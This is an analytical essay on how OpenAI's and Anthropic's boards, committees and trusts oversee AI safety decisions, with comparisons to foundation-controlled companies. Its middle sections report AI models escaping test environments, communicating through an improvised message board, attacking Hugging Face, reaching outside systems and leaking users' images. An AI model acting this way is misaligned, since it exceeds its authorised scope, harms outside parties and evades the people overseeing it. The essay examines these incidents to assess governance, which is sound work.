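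Microsoft's job offers made OpenAI employees' threat to leave very credible. The alternative also differed from the one in Weiss's example, because OpenAI's researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. A director who expected that to be more dangerous than Altman's return had a reason to reinstate him, even if she still thought he should go.

Toner told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that he definitely did not agree in November 2023. In Weiss's terms, they disagreed about the value of *V*, and no change to the board's legal powers would have resolved that disagreement.

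The terms OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general in 2025 give the nonprofit's safety decisions more legal protection, but the company still depends just as much on its staff and suppliers. A board could reduce this dependence before a crisis, for instance by using several suppliers of computing power and having a successor chief executive who is willing to defend the board's decision. Weiss warns against generalising from OpenAI and Anthropic, because two companies are too few to separate the effect of their structures from the effects of everything else about them.

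### Two delays that the committee requested

Zico Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its powers. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had also asked many other times for more information before a final review, and some of these requests also delayed the model. He reported no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain.

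Kolter chairs the committee, so he has some reason to present it as effective, but he was under oath and his claim was specific. He did not name the models or say how long they were delayed or what worried the committee, so it is unknown how much OpenAI lost because of the delays.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were short enough not to matter. The committee's influence would be clearer if managers had wanted to launch, objected to a long delay and then complied. The power to request more data may also be useful, because it lets a part-time committee slow a launch without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

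### Information before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release review, so the committee could have intervened only if someone had warned it in time.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings. Not For Private Gain gives a timeline based on the company's own disclosures. The models began to communicate through an improvised message board on 12 May. A team noticed this that month but did not understand its importance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

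OpenAI then took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but it is not known whether managers had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

If senior managers knew about these warnings and did not pass them on, the committee needed its own source of information. If they did not know either, the problem began with staff below them, who treated each event as a technical fault to repair. In both cases, a right to attend board meetings would have been too slow, because the attack came two weeks after the responders' advice and a board may easily go longer than that between meetings. A rule requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment to the committee within a day would not depend on an engineer recognising that the escape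 was important.

### Pauses and a shelved release

After the attack, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work several times, and these decisions had real costs.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Decision | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it plans to release, and puts its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and rapid gains in capability |
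| Late August or early September | Anthropic reveals a pause of several weeks in some training of unreleased models | Two incidents it had reported in late July |
| September | OpenAI suspends training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incidents in which agents reached outside systems |
| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
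| November | Anthropic moves the start of training for its next model from November to January | A precaution, according to its chief executive |

OpenAI said in August that it wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it restarted the largest run on 28 August. It later said the September suspension had put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom reports that in one of the incidents before the suspension, an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task, which led to a leak of users' images.

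Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The committee exists to make this kind of decision, but the report does not establish whether it ordered the shelving, asked for it or learned of it after managers had decided. Outsiders might infer from the committee's power to halt the release that it influenced the decision.

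*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two July incidents at Anthropic involved unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model. A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of caution than a pause before one, because customers, regulators and staff already expect a response, and resuming work without repairs could harm the company more than stopping.

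Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another. Amodei promised to extend the training delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

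The six weeks would cost Anthropic at most roughly $2.6 billion a quarter in revenue. This estimate assumes that all of Anthropic's revenue growth, which had been 45% a quarter, depended on the next model. A six-week delay would then leave revenue about 16% below where it would otherwise have been, because 1.45 to the power 6/13 is 1.19. The dollar figure applies that percentage to the latest quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion. The true cost is probably much lower, since Anthropic released improved models on 9 November and could keep selling them.

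Some of the work Anthropic did during the delay also helps its business. It used the time to make its model weights harder to steal, which protects investors by making it harder for competitors to copy its models, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic's business less because OpenAI had suspended its own most advanced training that autumn. In the game between two developers, a board loses less by waiting when its rival also waits. However, InfoCom's report left it unclear whether OpenAI's pause was still in force.

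The companies or their chief executives announced these pauses as management decisions. Directors may have approved them, or even demanded them in private. But while the pauses are good evidence that managers will sometimes give up speed for safety, they don't show that a board could force them to.

### Safety staff and OpenAI's oversight bodies

OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff in 2026, and outsiders cannot tell what part its directors played. Constantin reports that, in the dispute over whether the company had disbanded its preparedness team, a spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

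The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe separate leaders for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a single team remains. For the committee, it matters more whether someone below Jain still combines the evidence, since a model could look acceptable on each risk alone and still be dangerous when its abilities are combined. Nobody has shown that the committee approved the change or objected to it.

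OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, for allegedly sharing information improperly. In October, they wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they went beyond their jobs.

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni says he coordinated with board members and senior executives on his talks with other companies, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press.

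Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the evidence on both sides. A company may have to dismiss people who break confidentiality, and employees who lose their jobs have an interest in defending themselves. The letter's claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak matters more for oversight, because their silence would leave directors less informed even if OpenAI had good reasons for each dismissal.

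The three asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and not to use their dismissals as a reason to limit METR's access. A board committee could ask for the same rules without taking a side on the dismissals. It could also require the company to consult the committee before dismissing anyone who supplies evidence for the committee's investigations.

OpenAI promised the attorneys general that it would publish an annual report on its mission, which could answer some of these questions. The first was still due when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's record in September 2026. The group wants OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee delayed or changed a release, what managers told the committee before the Hugging Face attack, and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Without such details, the report might only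 describe the committee's powers again, which would not help readers judge whether the committee uses them.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's directors and trustees have never publicly overruled the company's executives, so outsiders have to judge them largely by what they allow. They have allowed the company to loosen some of its safety commitments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches the safeguards for a model to the danger it poses, using numbered safety levels. In 2023 the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had broken its promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that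 the current policy defined capability thresholds for level 4. But the policy still lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the original promise included.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Under the policy's terms since 2024, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors presumably approved this one. If so, it is one of the few important safety decisions at Anthropic that outsiders can connect to its board.

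The change fits Anthropic's argument that a developer must stay at the frontier to influence safety. But the leading American developers are so close together that a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead may seldom apply. It also relies on managers to judge how large their lead is, even though they have an interest in the answer.

Anthropic delayed its next model in November even though it had already dropped the promise. Its managers were evidently willing to slow down without an obligation. But directors, staff and outsiders can no longer point to a fixed commitment if future managers are less willing.

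The trustees reportedly took part in Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model. That would be evidence that executives consult them on important launches. It would be weak evidence of the trustees' power in a disagreement, unless the executives had first wanted a wider release.

### Why few vetoes prove little

Managers who expect a board or committee to refuse a model will usually fix or withdraw it before they ask for approval. A strong committee may therefore issue as few vetoes as a weak one, so the small number of known vetoes does not show that these boards and committees are weak.

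Suppose a company builds two dangerous models in a year. A strong committee would block any dangerous model that managers submitted, but managers anticipate this and hold back each one with a probability of 90%. The chance of a year without a veto is then 0.9², or 81%. With a weak committee, which never blocks anything, the chance is 100%. An observer who began with even odds that the committee is strong should lower her estimate only to 45% after a year without vetoes. If managers did not anticipate the committee's decisions and held back each dangerous model with a probability of only 10%, she should lower it to 1%.

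A large number of vetoes would be ambiguous too. It might mean that the committee was strict, or that managers kept submitting unsafe models because they expected most of them to pass. Outsiders would learn more from how the committee affected decisions that were still open, such as whether managers changed a model after the committee asked about it. In the public record of OpenAI and Anthropic, the 2023 dismissal is still the clearest case of directors overruling a chief executive who resisted, and they had to reverse it within a week.

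### Foundations that control companies

Foundations have controlled large companies for much longer than AI developers have had mission guardians. The foundations' use of power is also easier to observe, because some of it happens at shareholder meetings.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In 2025 the company was losing market share in weight-loss drugs to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The foundation then demanded faster and more extensive changes to the board than the directors would accept. In October the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair in November.

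This foundation had real power over the board, and neither a staff revolt nor investors forced it to back down. But it wanted commercial success, as the other investors did, so they had little reason to oppose its aims. OpenAI's directors could not rely on that kind of support in 2023.

In 2002 the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey wanted to sell the company so that the school the trust supports would not depend on a single investment. Employees and residents of the company's home town protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to block a sale. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

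The trust gave up a great deal of money, but only under strong pressure from a public official and the town. That pressure left its legal control over the company unchanged but made it much harder to use. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could put similar pressure on OpenAI's nonprofit. If they publicly supported its committee during a dispute over a dangerous model, the directors would have to fear opposition from them as well as from staff and investors.
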